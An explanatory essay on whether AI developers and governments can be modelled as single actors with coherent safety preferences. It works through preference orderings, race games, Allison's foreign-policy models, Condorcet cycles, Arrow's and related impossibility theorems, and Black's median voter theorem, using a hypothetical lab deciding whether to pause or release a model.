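# Whether AI developers and governments can be modelled as unitary actors with coherent safety preferences

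## What it means to treat a lab or a state as one actor

A unitary actor is a group that an analyst treats as a single decision maker with a single set of preferences. Most game-theoretic models of AI development treat labs (the companies that build the most capable AI systems) or countries this way. In these games, called race models, a handful of players each choose between speed and safety while their rivals do the same. The players' choices are safety policies, which are decisions that trade speed or openness against risk, such as pausing work on a model, restricting who may use it or releasing it to everyone.

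Labs and governments consist of people who disagree about safety decisions. Researchers who model AI races generally admit this and still treat each group as a single player, as scholars of war do. *To model war, we first need to make assumptions…*, a Game Theory 101 lesson on the causes of war, sets out the usual assumptions. The modeller treats a state as one entity that pursues the national interest, however benevolent that interest may be, and leaves out any split between leaders and citizens. The lesson grants that such splits exist, but adds that they exist alongside the problems between states. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but a weaker one if a split changes what the player wants or leaves it with no definite preferences. Whether that can happen depends on what it means to have preferences.

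### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

A player in a game is whoever chooses among the available moves. To predict what a player will do, the modeller needs its preference ordering, a ranking of options that is complete and transitive. The ranking is complete if, for any two options, the player either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a player that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

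These conditions demand less than the word "rational" suggests. A political scientist and game theorist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva reduces them to the requirement that people have preferences and that those preferences are not circular. He points to published models whose players care about others, struggle to control their own behaviour, or neglect to collect information they know is available and relevant. A player only has to act as its ranking of preferences implies, whether or not it consciously calculates.

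Numbers can represent any complete, transitive ranking of a finite set of options. For each option x, let u(x) be the number of options that the player ranks no higher than x, including x itself. If x ranks at least as high as y, then by transitivity every option counted for y is also counted for x, so u(x) is at least as large as u(y). If x ranks strictly higher than y, then x's count also includes x, which y's does not, so u(x) is larger. Completeness guarantees that the player can rank every pair of options, so the counts reproduce the ranking exactly. This makes u a utility function, and at this stage "the player maximises utility" means only that the player takes the option it ranks highest.

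A ranking that runs in a circle has no utility function. If a player prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself. As the Duck of Minerva post explains, someone with such preferences can still choose between any two of the options but has no favourite among all three. An incomplete ranking, in which the player cannot compare some pair of options, has no utility function either, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

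Numbers built by counting show only the order of the options, so 3, 2 and 1 mean the same as 300, 2 and 1. Order is enough when every choice leads to a certain result, which is seldom the case with a new AI model. For risky choices, modellers use expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This makes the size of the gaps between the numbers matter. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what extra conditions a player's preferences must meet for this to make sense. The main one is that combining two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never reverses the player's preference between them. If the conditions hold, only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

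The post has a small example, a traveller deciding whether to set out in bad weather, and its formula serves equally well for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Let a be the utility of holding the model back, t the utility of a release that goes well, a − c the utility of a release that goes badly, and p the probability that it goes well. The developer releases if

p × t + (1 − p) × (a − c) > a,

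which rearranges to p > c / (t − a + c). (The post's prose turns this condition round by mistake, but the formula is clear.) Take invented values of 10 for a good release, 4 for holding back and −2 for a bad release. Then c is 6, and the developer releases only if the chance of success is above one half. Now lower the value of holding back from 4 to 0 and leave the rest alone. The order of the three outcomes has not changed, but the threshold drops to one in six. At a 40 per cent chance of success the developer holds back in the first case and releases in the second. Two colleagues can therefore agree on which outcomes are better than which, agree on the odds, and still want opposite policies.

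### From a ranking to a game

When a player has rivals, its result depends on their actions as well as its own, so the ranking has to cover combinations of actions. A player's best reply is the action it prefers, given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best reply to the others', so no player can gain by changing only its own action.

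Two labs that can each be careful or race have four possible outcomes to rank. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual care to a mutual race. In a coordination game, each lab does best by matching the other, so there is more than one equilibrium, and play depends on what each expects the other to do. In chicken, another standard game, there is an equilibrium in which either lab races and the other gives way. The table shows how similar the three games are, using the version of the coordination game in which mutual care is best for both labs.

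| Game | Each lab's ranking, best first | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a racing rival | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone; both careful; both race; careful alone | race | race | both race |
| Chicken | race alone; both careful; careful alone; both race | race | be careful | one races, the other is careful |
| Coordination game | both careful; race alone; both race; careful alone | be careful | race | both careful, or both race |

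Swapping the ranking of the two worst outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma turns it into chicken, and swapping the two best turns it into the coordination game. If half of a lab's leaders think falling behind is worse than an all-out race and the other half think the reverse, an analyst cannot yet say which game the lab is in.

An analyst also cannot infer an actor's preference ranking from the outcome alone. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, an article on theories of foreign policy, stress that the only equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is an outcome that both players rank third out of four. A lab that races may therefore sincerely prefer that everyone slow down, even if it has no internal politics.

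### Four claims in one assumption

To model a lab as a unitary actor with coherent safety preferences is to make four claims about it.

- There is one chooser: a single person or body, or something that works like one, settles the lab's policy.
- The chooser's ranking is consistent, that is, complete and transitive.
- The ranking is stable for as long as the model is supposed to apply.
- The ranking is about safety policies, and does not merely touch them through their effect on revenue or market share.

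Teachers of international relations routinely separate most of these claims. *318 IR Lecture 8* lists ordered preferences, transitive preferences, stable preferences and the unitary actor as separate assumptions of the rational choice model. They are worth keeping separate because any one can fail while the rest hold.

Treating a lab or a state as one actor with coherent preferences assumes that it has a single chooser and that this chooser ranks the options consistently. If a lab's security staff decide who gets access to a new model while its product managers decide the launch date, the lab has no single chooser. Both groups may have consistent and stable views about safety, yet their two decisions combine into a policy that perhaps nobody at the lab would have chosen. A founder with complete control over a company is a single chooser, but he has no consistent ranking if he considers option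 A safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A.

Stability is easy to overlook because the definition of a preference ordering does not require it. The Duck of Minerva post, in a reply to a reader, says that changing preferences do not breach its requirement, which is true at any one moment. But a race usually has several rounds. If a lab has one consistent ranking in January and another in June, after half the board has left, a rival that planned around the January ranking has planned for preferences the lab no longer holds. The modeller then needs a rule for how the ranking changes, or has to treat the lab before and after as two players. A difference in patience alone can have a similar effect. Bendor and Hammond note that actors with identical goals will value the same option differently if some of them discount the future more steeply. This applies to pausing a model, because the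 drawbacks come early and the benefits come late.

Formal definitions of a unitary actor with coherent preferences do not specify whether those preferences include safety. A lab could have a single owner and a fully consistent ranking of outcomes that stays the same for ten years, yet care only about money. It would still choose safety policies coherently, because accidents cost money. Consistent behaviour is therefore no evidence that a lab values safety for its own sake rather than for the money it saves. The difference becomes visible when safety conflicts with revenue.

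### Literal and "as if" readings

When people say that a lab or a country wants something, they may mean literally that the group has preferences in addition to those of its members. They may instead mean that the group behaves as a single decision maker with some preference ordering would, even though the group itself has no preferences. On this "as if" reading, the modeller talks about preferences because it is convenient.

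Anthony de Jasay stated the "as if" reading unusually frankly in *The State* (1985). According to Liberty Matters' *How Should the State be Modeled?*, which quotes him at length, he considered two ways of looking at a state. The first treats it as a machine without goals, so what it does has to be explained through the people who work the levers. The second merges the machine with its operators into an institution that "behaves as it would if it had a will of its own". He took the second view because it seemed to him richer in plausible consequences, and he denied that it was any more realistic. In 2010 he defended the choice by calling the alternative a witches' cauldron, which one may be able to describe but which defies theory.

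The essay in Liberty Matters disputes that last point. It proposes to model a government as a contest among people who each want to control its machinery. They share some interests (perhaps none of them wants the machinery removed) and conflict on others (each would rather run it himself). The rules of the contest, such as elections, shape what the contestants do, so a theorist can still predict patterns of behaviour by comparing different rules. This seems right, and it answers the argument that the only alternative to a unitary actor is chaos. But this approach takes more work, because an analyst of two rival labs would now have to model one game between the labs and another inside each. Bendor and Hammond say that scholars of international relations assume unitary actors mainly to avoid that extra work, which frees them to study the relations between states.

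The "as if" reading is easier to defend because it drops the claim that there is literally one chooser. It still requires consistency, because choices that form a cycle while circumstances stay the same fit no preference ordering. It also requires preferences to be stable over the period the model covers. Saying that the single actor is only a model answers the objection that groups have no minds, but not the objection that a group's decisions may not fit any ranking.

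### The dispute in the study of foreign policy

Political scientists have debated whether a state can be treated as one actor since the 1960s. The starting point was Allison (1968), *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a summary of his doctoral dissertation prepared for the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association. A journal article followed in 1969 and the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971. Graham Allison objected that nearly everyone who explained foreign policy, scholars and newspaper readers alike, did so by showing how a nation's action was a reasonable way to reach its goals. He called this a productive shorthand, but one that hides how policy comes from a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors.

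He set out three models and applied each to the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962, imposed after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles on the island.

In Model I, the nation is a rational actor with one set of goals, one set of perceived options and one estimate of what would follow from each. It therefore has unified beliefs as well as unified goals, which matters a lot where people disagree mainly about how dangerous a technology is. In this model, the United States considered six options, from doing nothing to an air strike or an invasion, and chose the blockade because it showed resolve, left the next step to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and took advantage of American naval strength.

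In Model II, organisational process, a government's conduct is the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures, which leaders can disturb much more than they can control. Bendor and Hammond single out one of its better applications, the suggestion that Soviet crews built the missile sites in their characteristic pattern simply because they always built them that way. In Model III, bureaucratic politics, officials with different aims and different amounts of power bargain, and the result may be something none of them intended.

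Allison explained the difference with a chess game shown on a screen. A viewer who sees only the moves will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, the viewer might suspect that several semi-independent organisations are moving the pieces by routine, or that several players with separate aims are bargaining over each move. For example, advancing a rook might lose its side a knight but make the rook the main defender of that part of the board. This would be a mistake by a single player but a success for a player who represents the rook. Outsiders who watch a lab's releases and pauses are largely in the same position as the viewer.

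Allison explained that Model I also leads analysts to infer goals from actions, so that if a nation did something, it must have had a goal that the act served. His example was the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which spent heavily on missile defence while it seemed to pursue better relations with the United States. He observed that the two looked contradictory only to someone who expected the country to behave as a consistent, unitary actor.

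Bendor and Hammond admired Allison's project but argued that he made Model I too crude to be a fair test. His rational actor seems to have one goal at a time, makes one decision at one moment, faces no uncertainty and gives no systematic thought to the other side's reply. Rational choice theory requires none of this. It allows an actor to have many conflicting goals, with a utility function that settles the trade-offs among them. They concluded that *Essence of Decision* does not justify the belief that unitary models cannot explain the missile crisis. The same argument applies to labs. An actor with two goals might both publish warnings about its technology and hurry to sell it, so a company that does both is not necessarily incoherent. Better evidence against a unitary actor would be a set of choices that no weighting of goals could produce. *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy,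 and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein's review of the revised 1999 edition, found some of the book's original conceptual problems still unresolved.

The most useful part of Bendor and Hammond's 1992 article classifies models of policymaking by four assumptions: how many decision makers there are, whether their goals agree, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether their information is complete. The first two assumptions give three basic types: one decision maker, many with the same goals, and many with conflicting goals. The other two divide each type into four, making twelve kinds of model. Allison's Model I has a single, perfectly rational decision maker with complete information. Allison meant Models II and III as rivals, but both may well belong in the same category, with many imperfectly rational decision makers, conflicting goals and incomplete information, which makes it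 hard to say how they differ.

The members of an organisation can all want the same thing, though many critics of the unitary actor assume that many people must mean many goals. In the middle type, people agree completely about goals but still have to decide who tells what to whom, which is hard when each of them has different, incomplete and unreliable information. A lab in which everyone wants to prevent a disaster can still release a dangerous model because a test result went to the wrong person. Such a lab has no conflict of preferences to resolve, and better communication channels would bring it closer to a unitary actor.

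Bendor and Hammond say that a government of the first type, with one perfectly rational decision maker, will have consistent (transitive) preferences because it is assumed to be unitary and rational. If the model instead has many decision makers whose goals conflict, the group's ranking may not be transitive, even if every individual is perfectly rational.

Earlier debate had left vague what makes an explanation of foreign policy domestic. In *Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations*, James Fearon (1998) argued that this depends on the theory with which the explanation is contrasted. If that theory treats states as unitary and rational, a domestic explanation is one in which politics inside at least one state leads to a worse policy than a unitary actor would have chosen. If the theory also assumes that states differ only in relative power, it is enough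 for the explanation to appeal to a state's institutions, its culture or its leaders' aims, even when every state acts as a unitary actor.

Claims about AI labs often mix two kinds of explanation. "This lab is more cautious because its founders worry about catastrophe" refers to something inside the lab, but it is compatible with treating the lab as a unitary actor, since it only describes how that actor ranks outcomes. "This lab released the model because its sales side outmanoeuvred its researchers" attributes the release to a conflict inside the lab. If that is true, a game-theoretic model with one player per lab may give the wrong answer.

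### A lab with three blocs

A simplified lab makes it possible to test these ideas one at a time. It has three blocs, each a set of people who share one preference ordering. The safety bloc's job is to find out what harm a model could do. The commercial bloc answers for customers, revenue and investors. The policy bloc deals with governments and the public, and any rules they may impose. The lab has finished training a new model and must choose one of three options: a pause, in which nobody outside gets the model and work on its successor stops; a limited release to selected users; or a full release to anyone who wants it.

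The example still treats each bloc within the lab as a unitary actor, although a real safety team has disagreements of its own. But it allows for conflict between the blocs, so the lab needs an aggregation rule, which is any procedure that turns the members' preferences into a group preference or choice. The rule might be a majority vote, a chief executive's decision, a formula that adds up utilities, or a written policy specifying in advance which test results require a pause. The theory assumes that a single person with conflicting goals has a utility function that resolves the conflict, whereas the lab has only its aggregation rule. A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits what any such rule can achieve.

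## Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose that each of the lab's three blocs has one vote, and that they rank the options like this.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | pause | limited release | full release |
| Policy | limited release | full release | pause |
| Commercial | full release | pause | limited release |

Unusually, the commercial bloc would rather wait than ship a restricted product, perhaps because doing so annoys customers and shows competitors what is coming. But its ranking is complete and transitive, like the other two, so any of the three blocs could be a player in a race model on its own.

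The safety and commercial blocs prefer a pause to a limited release. The safety and policy blocs prefer a limited release to a full one. The policy and commercial blocs prefer a full release to a pause. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, which creates a majority cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) points out that the group has no best option here, even though every member has one.

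This is a problem for a race model, which depends on the lab having a best reply to whatever its rival does. If the table shows how the blocs rank the options when the rival is racing, the lab has no best reply, because for every option there is another that a majority prefers.

### Whoever orders the votes picks the result

Committees usually vote on two options, drop the loser and put the winner against whatever is left, so the voting does not cycle. In this lab, the result depends on which two options come first.

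| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| limited or full | limited | limited or pause | pause |
| pause or full | full | full or limited | limited |
| pause or limited | pause | pause or full | full |

The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who wants a full release only has to schedule it last. Slantchev (2005), in *Domestic Politics and Social Choice*, demonstrates the same thing with three of President Kennedy's advisers choosing between a blockade, military action and diplomacy during the Cuban missile crisis. With the rankings Slantchev invents for them, Kennedy could get the advisers to recommend any of the three options without revealing which he wanted. An outsider who infers a lab's goals from its decisions may therefore be learning the chair's goals instead. Morrow (1988), in *Social Choice and System Structure in World Politics*,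 similarly argues that what happens between states depends on how structure and preferences interact, not on either alone.

The table assumes that the blocs vote for the option they prefer at each stage, without looking ahead. Suppose instead that they know one another's rankings and the order of the votes. If the first vote is between limited and full release, the policy bloc can see that limited release would then lose to a pause, which it likes least. It therefore votes for full release, even though limited release is its favourite, and full release wins both votes. Looking ahead changes which order leads to which result, but the chair can still obtain any of the three.

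Foresight has a different effect if there is no agenda and any majority may replace the current policy at any time. *Stability of Decision Systems* (1980) considers voters who refuse to replace a with b if b might then be replaced by some c that they like less than a. Suppose the lab is pausing. A majority prefers a full release, but the commercial bloc can foresee that another majority would then replace the full release with a limited one, its worst outcome, so it does not vote to end the pause. The same reasoning stops the safety bloc from replacing a limited release and the policy bloc from replacing a full release. The lab therefore keeps whatever policy it started with and looks like a single actor with stable preferences, even though its majority preferences are circular.

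### How often random rankings produce a cycle

Three voters who each strictly rank three options can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, where a profile is a list of everyone's rankings. Of these, 12 are cyclic, or 5.6 per cent. Each of the three links in a cycle needs at least two voters to support it, which makes at least six supporting votes in all. No voter can support all three links, because that voter's own ranking would then be circular. So each voter supports exactly two links and opposes one, and each opposes a different one. Only one ranking opposes a given link while supporting the other two, so the three voters must hold three particular rankings, which they can divide among themselves in six ways. A cycle can run in either direction, which gives 12 cyclic profiles.

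With three options, the share approaches 1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8 per cent, as the number of voters grows. Adding options raises it further.

These figures assume an impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely and voters form their rankings independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much rarer. Suppose the voters come from a large population in which majorities prefer limited release to a pause, a pause to full release, and limited release to full release. As the sample of voters grows, its majorities become more likely to match the population's, so the chance of a cycle falls towards zero. If the population's own majorities form a cycle, the chance rises towards one. The 8.8 per cent figure depends on an exact balance between rankings,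 which there is no reason to expect at a lab.

Colleagues read the same test results and talk to each other, and their jobs affect what they want. In the example, the cycle would disappear if the commercial bloc ranked full release first, limited release second and a pause last, because limited release would then beat both alternatives. To find out whether a particular lab has a cycle, one would need to ask its sales staff what they think of restricted launches, since the random benchmark doesn't measure their preferences.

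### What Arrow proved

The obvious response to the cycle is to look for a better aggregation rule than majority rule. Earlier writers had studied voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them all.

Take a finite group with at least two members and a fixed list of at least three options. Each member has a complete, transitive ranking of the options, which may include ties. The conditions are:

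- Unrestricted preferences: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Transitive result: the result is always a complete, transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Unanimity: if every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how its members rank x against y.
- No dictator: there is no member whose strict preference between any two options is always the group's preference too, whatever the others want.

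Arrow's theorem states that no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets every one except the transitive result.

The proof assumes the first four conditions and shows that the group must then have a dictator. A coalition is decisive if, for any options x and y, the group strictly prefers x to y whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever anyone else prefers. The whole group is decisive by unanimity. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive coalitions until it reaches one with a single member, who is the dictator.

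It first shows that a coalition with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose that a coalition G can get x ranked above y when everyone outside G wants the opposite. Suppose also that everyone in G ranks x first, y second and z third, while everyone else puts y above both x and z and ranks x against z however they like. The group ranks x above y because G has that power, and y above z because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. Only G's members had to prefer x to z. By independence, the group's ranking of x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two options, so G can always get x ranked above z. The same argument with the options in different roles covers every other pair.

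The next step is to show that a decisive coalition with two or more members contains a smaller decisive coalition, and the lab's rankings are enough to do so. Suppose that the safety and policy blocs together are decisive. Both blocs prefer a limited release to a full one, so the lab does too. The remaining question is how the lab ranks a pause against a full release.

- If it ranks the pause higher, the safety bloc has prevailed against both other blocs. By the previous step, the safety bloc is decisive alone.
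- If it does not, it ranks full release at least level with a pause. Since it ranks limited release above full release, it must also rank limited release above a pause. Only the policy bloc wants that, so the policy bloc is decisive alone.

The argument works for any decisive coalition split into two parts, with everyone outside the coalition taking the place of the commercial bloc. Because the group is finite, repeated splitting must end with a single decisive member, who is a dictator. The proof uses the same preference profile as Condorcet's cycle, which helps explain why Livson and Prokopenko (2025) titled their paper *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*.

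Arrow's theorem implies that an organisation's collective preferences are not guaranteed to be coherent, but it does not show that any given organisation is incoherent. Majority rule gives a coherent ranking in 204 of the 216 profiles counted above, and a lab whose members' preferences fit one of those profiles has coherent majority preferences as long as they don't change. Slantchev makes this limit clear, but then concludes that group irrationality is very likely in states because they have many citizens and many options. That conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which contains no probabilities. His lecture ends by observing that we do not see the wild cycling that the theory might lead one to expect.

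### Whether the conditions describe a lab or a ministry

Arrow required a rule to handle every profile because he imagined someone choosing the rule before learning what people want. A modeller who writes "Lab A" into a game without asking anyone at Lab A is in the same position. The requirement can be too strong when the modeller knows something about the members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of selfish people dividing a pie, where the rule need not handle someone who wants a smaller slice. Labs choose whom they hire, and people who hate the company's direction often leave, so some rankings may never occur there. For example, if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on a line from pause to full release, majorities cannot cycle. A ministry has less control over who joins, since its procedures have to work under ministers of any party. The theorem also still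 holds under many restrictions, because full variety over just three of the options is enough for the usual proofs.

Arrow's unanimity condition is open to question because members can agree for incompatible reasons. One bloc might support a limited release because it is sure the trial will expose dangers and end the project, while another supports it because it is sure the trial will go well. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence of what the lab should want. A ministry can also violate the condition by obeying a statute that fixes the order in which it must consider its options. The ministry then has a coherent ranking that no official's preferences affect, even when all of them would like to depart from it.

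Unanimity also conflicts with the division of authority. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule which accepts all profiles and respects unanimity can avoid cycles if at least two members each have the final say over some pair of options. Sen was thinking of personal freedom, but organisations often give members the final say too. In a lab without the policy bloc, the safety bloc might decide between limited and full release because it controls access, and the commercial bloc between full release and a pause because it controls launches. The safety bloc chooses limited over full release, the commercial bloc chooses full release over a pause, and both prefer a pause to limited release. This produces the same cycle without a majority vote. Critics reply that Sen described rights badly. They might say that each department in a lab controls an action, not how the company ranks two outcomes, which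 would be a reason to model the departments as separate players.

Independence is the condition that familiar voting methods break most often. One is the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third, and the totals rank the options. Totals are numbers, so they cannot run in a circle. (In the three-bloc lab every option gets six points, a three-way tie.)

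Three members of a five-person board rank a pause first, limited release second and full release third. The other two rank limited release first, full release second and a pause third. If each member gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third, limited release wins with 12 points, against 11 for a pause and 7 for full release. Then a bad test result persuades the two members to move full release to last place. A pause now wins with 13 points, while limited release still has 12. The board's ranking of these two options has reversed, although no member has changed which of the two they prefer.

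Suppose that the rankings are the original ones and a regulator bans full release, which the board was not going to choose anyway. If the board keeps its old totals, limited release still wins, 12 to 11, but only because of how members ranked the banned option. If it scores the two remaining options afresh, with two points for first place and one for second, the pause wins by 8 to 7. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces Arrow's result mainly to the combination of two demands. Independence requires the choice to ignore preferences about unavailable options, so keeping the old totals violates it. What he calls fixity requires a single group preference relation, the same whatever is available, to settle every choice. Scoring afresh violates fixity because the ban reverses the group's ranking of limited release and the pause.

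A modeller who assigns a lab one utility function needs fixity but not independence, so independence is the condition to give up, at least for this purpose. Saari goes further in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, arguing that independence was always a mistake because it discards the information that members' rankings are transitive. In the three-bloc lab, the votes on the three pairs would be the same if two members had circular preferences in one direction and the third in the other. A rule that treats each pair separately cannot distinguish those circular preferences from the members' actual transitive ones. Saari recommends methods that use the whole ranking, such as the Borda count, but it is less clear that labs or ministries work this way. A board that votes on one motion against the status quo compares only one pair. A bargain in which one side gives way on what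 it cares about less does break independence, but it also relies on strength of feeling, which rankings omit.

Many companies have one person who decides, and if a lab has a dictator in Arrow's sense, it has that person's ranking and no aggregation problem. But Arrow's definition concerns agreement between a member and the group, and a member may agree with the group without having any power over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three on which one member, Zelig, always copies the person nearest him. He is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he counts as a dictator over the preference profiles that can arise, though he leads nobody. Similarly, a chief executive whose views always match company policy might be following that policy rather than setting it.

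### Settling for less than a ranking

Theorists have tried to weaken the remaining condition, that the result be transitive. One proposal requires only quasi-transitivity, meaning that strict preference must be transitive but indifference need not be. Sen found a rule that meets this weaker requirement and all of Arrow's other conditions, but the rule was unattractive, and Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every such rule is.

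His theorem applies when there are at least three options. If a rule accepts every profile, always gives a complete and quasi-transitive result, and satisfies unanimity and independence, then the group contains an oligarchy, a set of one or more members with two powers. If all of them strictly prefer x to y, so does the group. If even one of them strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x at least as high as y. An oligarchy with only one member is a dictator. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, calls this arrangement a liberum veto oligarchy and considers it as embarrassing as Arrow's original dilemma.

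Suppose the safety and policy blocs are the lab's oligarchs. They agree that limited release is better than full release, so the lab strictly prefers limited release. They disagree about how a pause compares with each kind of release, so the lab is indifferent between a pause and either one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the pause the same number as both limited release and full release, while giving limited release a higher number than full release. The lab's preferences rule out a full release but do not determine whether it will pause.

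A still weaker requirement is acyclicity, which only forbids strict preferences from running in a circle. With a finite list of options, this guarantees at least one option to which the group prefers nothing else. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein (1972) proved the main result here, which Ferejohn and Grether (1977) restate in *Some new impossibility theorems*. It applies to any rule that gives acyclic preferences for every profile and satisfies unanimity, independence and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if the group ranks x at least level with y, and one member then moves towards x while nobody moves the other way, the group strictly prefers x. With at least three options and at least four members, someone must then have a veto, meaning that whenever that person strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x at least level with y. If ties leave the existing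 policy in place, that person is a veto player, whose agreement is needed to change policy.

The theorem does not hold for groups of only three members. Suppose the lab chooses between limited and full release by majority vote. A pause beats either kind of release if at least as many blocs favour the pause as oppose it, ties if its opponents outnumber its supporters by one, and loses otherwise. No cycle can occur under this rule. No bloc has a veto either, because the other two can outvote it when the choice is between limited and full release. With the blocs' rankings from the table, a pause beats limited release, limited release beats full release, and a pause ties with full release. The lab therefore has a best option, the pause, but again no utility function fits all three comparisons.

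Positive responsiveness is also a demanding condition for an organisation to meet. Supermajority rules violate it, since one changed vote often leaves a deadlock in place, but they can prevent cycles. Suppose a board of nine ranks one option above another only if seven members do. Each link in a cycle of three options would then have at most two opponents, making at most six in all, but each of the nine members would have to oppose at least one link. No cycle is therefore possible, but any three members can block a change. With m options, the required majority must exceed (m − 1)/m of the votes to rule out every cycle, so the threshold approaches unanimity as the number of options grows.

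The same trade-off appears without any assumption about responsiveness. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows that if an acyclic rule satisfies unrestricted preferences, unanimity and independence, and there are more options than members, then some member can veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions. The share of pairs that some member can veto approaches one as the number of options grows. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) considers vetoes held by coalitions, and so gets impossibility results without needing more options than members. A lab with a few blocs will easily have more options than blocs, because release dates, access lists and safeguards combine into dozens of possible policies. An acyclic rule that meets the other conditions will therefore give some bloc a veto over many of the pairwise choices.

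### Buchanan's objection

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), the economist James Buchanan objected to requiring a group ranking at all. He thought that Arrow had wrongly applied a property of individual choice to groups. He wrote that voting and markets rest on an individualism that "presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their later book available on Econlib, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock therefore ask theorists to specify which decision-making unit they mean before they call anything rational.

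This is an attractive view of how people should govern themselves. A group can have a fair procedure for reaching decisions without having a will, and a cycle at least means that people who lose one vote may be in the majority on the next. Arrow replied in the second edition of his book that a transitive ranking makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. Suppose that one committee at the lab compares a pause with a limited release, another compares a limited release with a full release, and the board then chooses between the two winners. Given the three blocs' majorities, the board chooses a pause. If the first committee instead compares a pause with a full release, the board chooses a limited release. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that this kind of path independence needs only quasi-transitivity, so Arrow's argument does not justify requiring full transitivity.

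But a modeller who wants to treat the lab as a player in a game cannot defend the model with Buchanan's objection, because if groups need not have preference orderings, that is a reason to doubt models that give them one. How much of an ordering a model needs depends on what it calculates. Acyclic preferences are enough to find a best reply when the lab has a few options whose outcomes are certain, although a lab with several unbeaten options may choose any of them. A utility function for the lab requires a full ranking, ties included, and expected utility requires more.

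## Whether disagreement about safety lies on one line

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that have to cope with every possible combination of preferences. If the people in a lab disagree in an orderly way, majority rule may give the lab a full ranking after all. There is a simple argument that they do:

1. Disagreement about safety runs along a line from caution to speed.
2. Each member has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side.
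3. Majority preference is then transitive, and the median member's favourite beats every other option, as Duncan Black proved in 1948.

A modeller can therefore represent the lab as a single player with its median member's preferences. The argument is attractive because members can disagree about what to do, as long as they agree on what they are choosing between.

### Black's theorem

A group has single-peaked preferences if the options can be put in one left-to-right order where each member has a favourite and likes the options less the further they are from it in either direction. The median member is the one in the middle when the members line up by favourite in that order.

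Suppose a board of five has to decide how many months to test a model before releasing it.

| Director | Ranking of testing times in months, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 0 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 0, 12 |
| 4 | 3, 6, 12, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 3, 6, 12 |

Director 3, the median, favours six months of testing. Six months beats twelve because directors 3, 4 and 5 all favour six months or less. It beats both three months and no testing because directors 1, 2 and 3 all favour six months or more. The same reasoning works for any odd number of directors, since the median director and everyone on one side always form a majority.

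The whole majority ranking is transitive because every pair of options has a winner and no three options form a cycle. The number of directors is odd and none of them ranks two options equally, so every pair has a winner. Preferences over any three options are still single-peaked when the rest are ignored, so one of the three beats the other two, which rules out a cycle. On this board, the ranking is 6, 3, 12, 0.

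The board's ranking differs slightly from director 3's, which puts no testing above twelve months. Under Black's theorem, the group's first choice is the median member's favourite, but their lower rankings can differ. If a customer's deadline and a regulator's demand left only zero and twelve months as options, the board would choose twelve, even though director 3 prefers zero. A modeller who copies the median director's whole utility function into a game can therefore wrongly predict what the board would choose when its favourite is unavailable.

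The median rule also gives members no reason to misstate what they want. If each director names a favourite and the board adopts the median, director 1 gains nothing by asking for two years, because the median stays at six months. She could change it only by asking for less than six months, which would move the result further from her favourite.

Even if all the options lie on one line, preferences may not be single-peaked. Someone might think that a moderate slowdown gives away a lab's lead without making anyone much safer, and so rank full speed first, a complete halt second and a moderate pace last. The commercial bloc in the three-bloc lab has this kind of ranking. Putting the options in a different order can't make all three blocs' preferences single-peaked, because whichever option is in the middle is some bloc's last choice.

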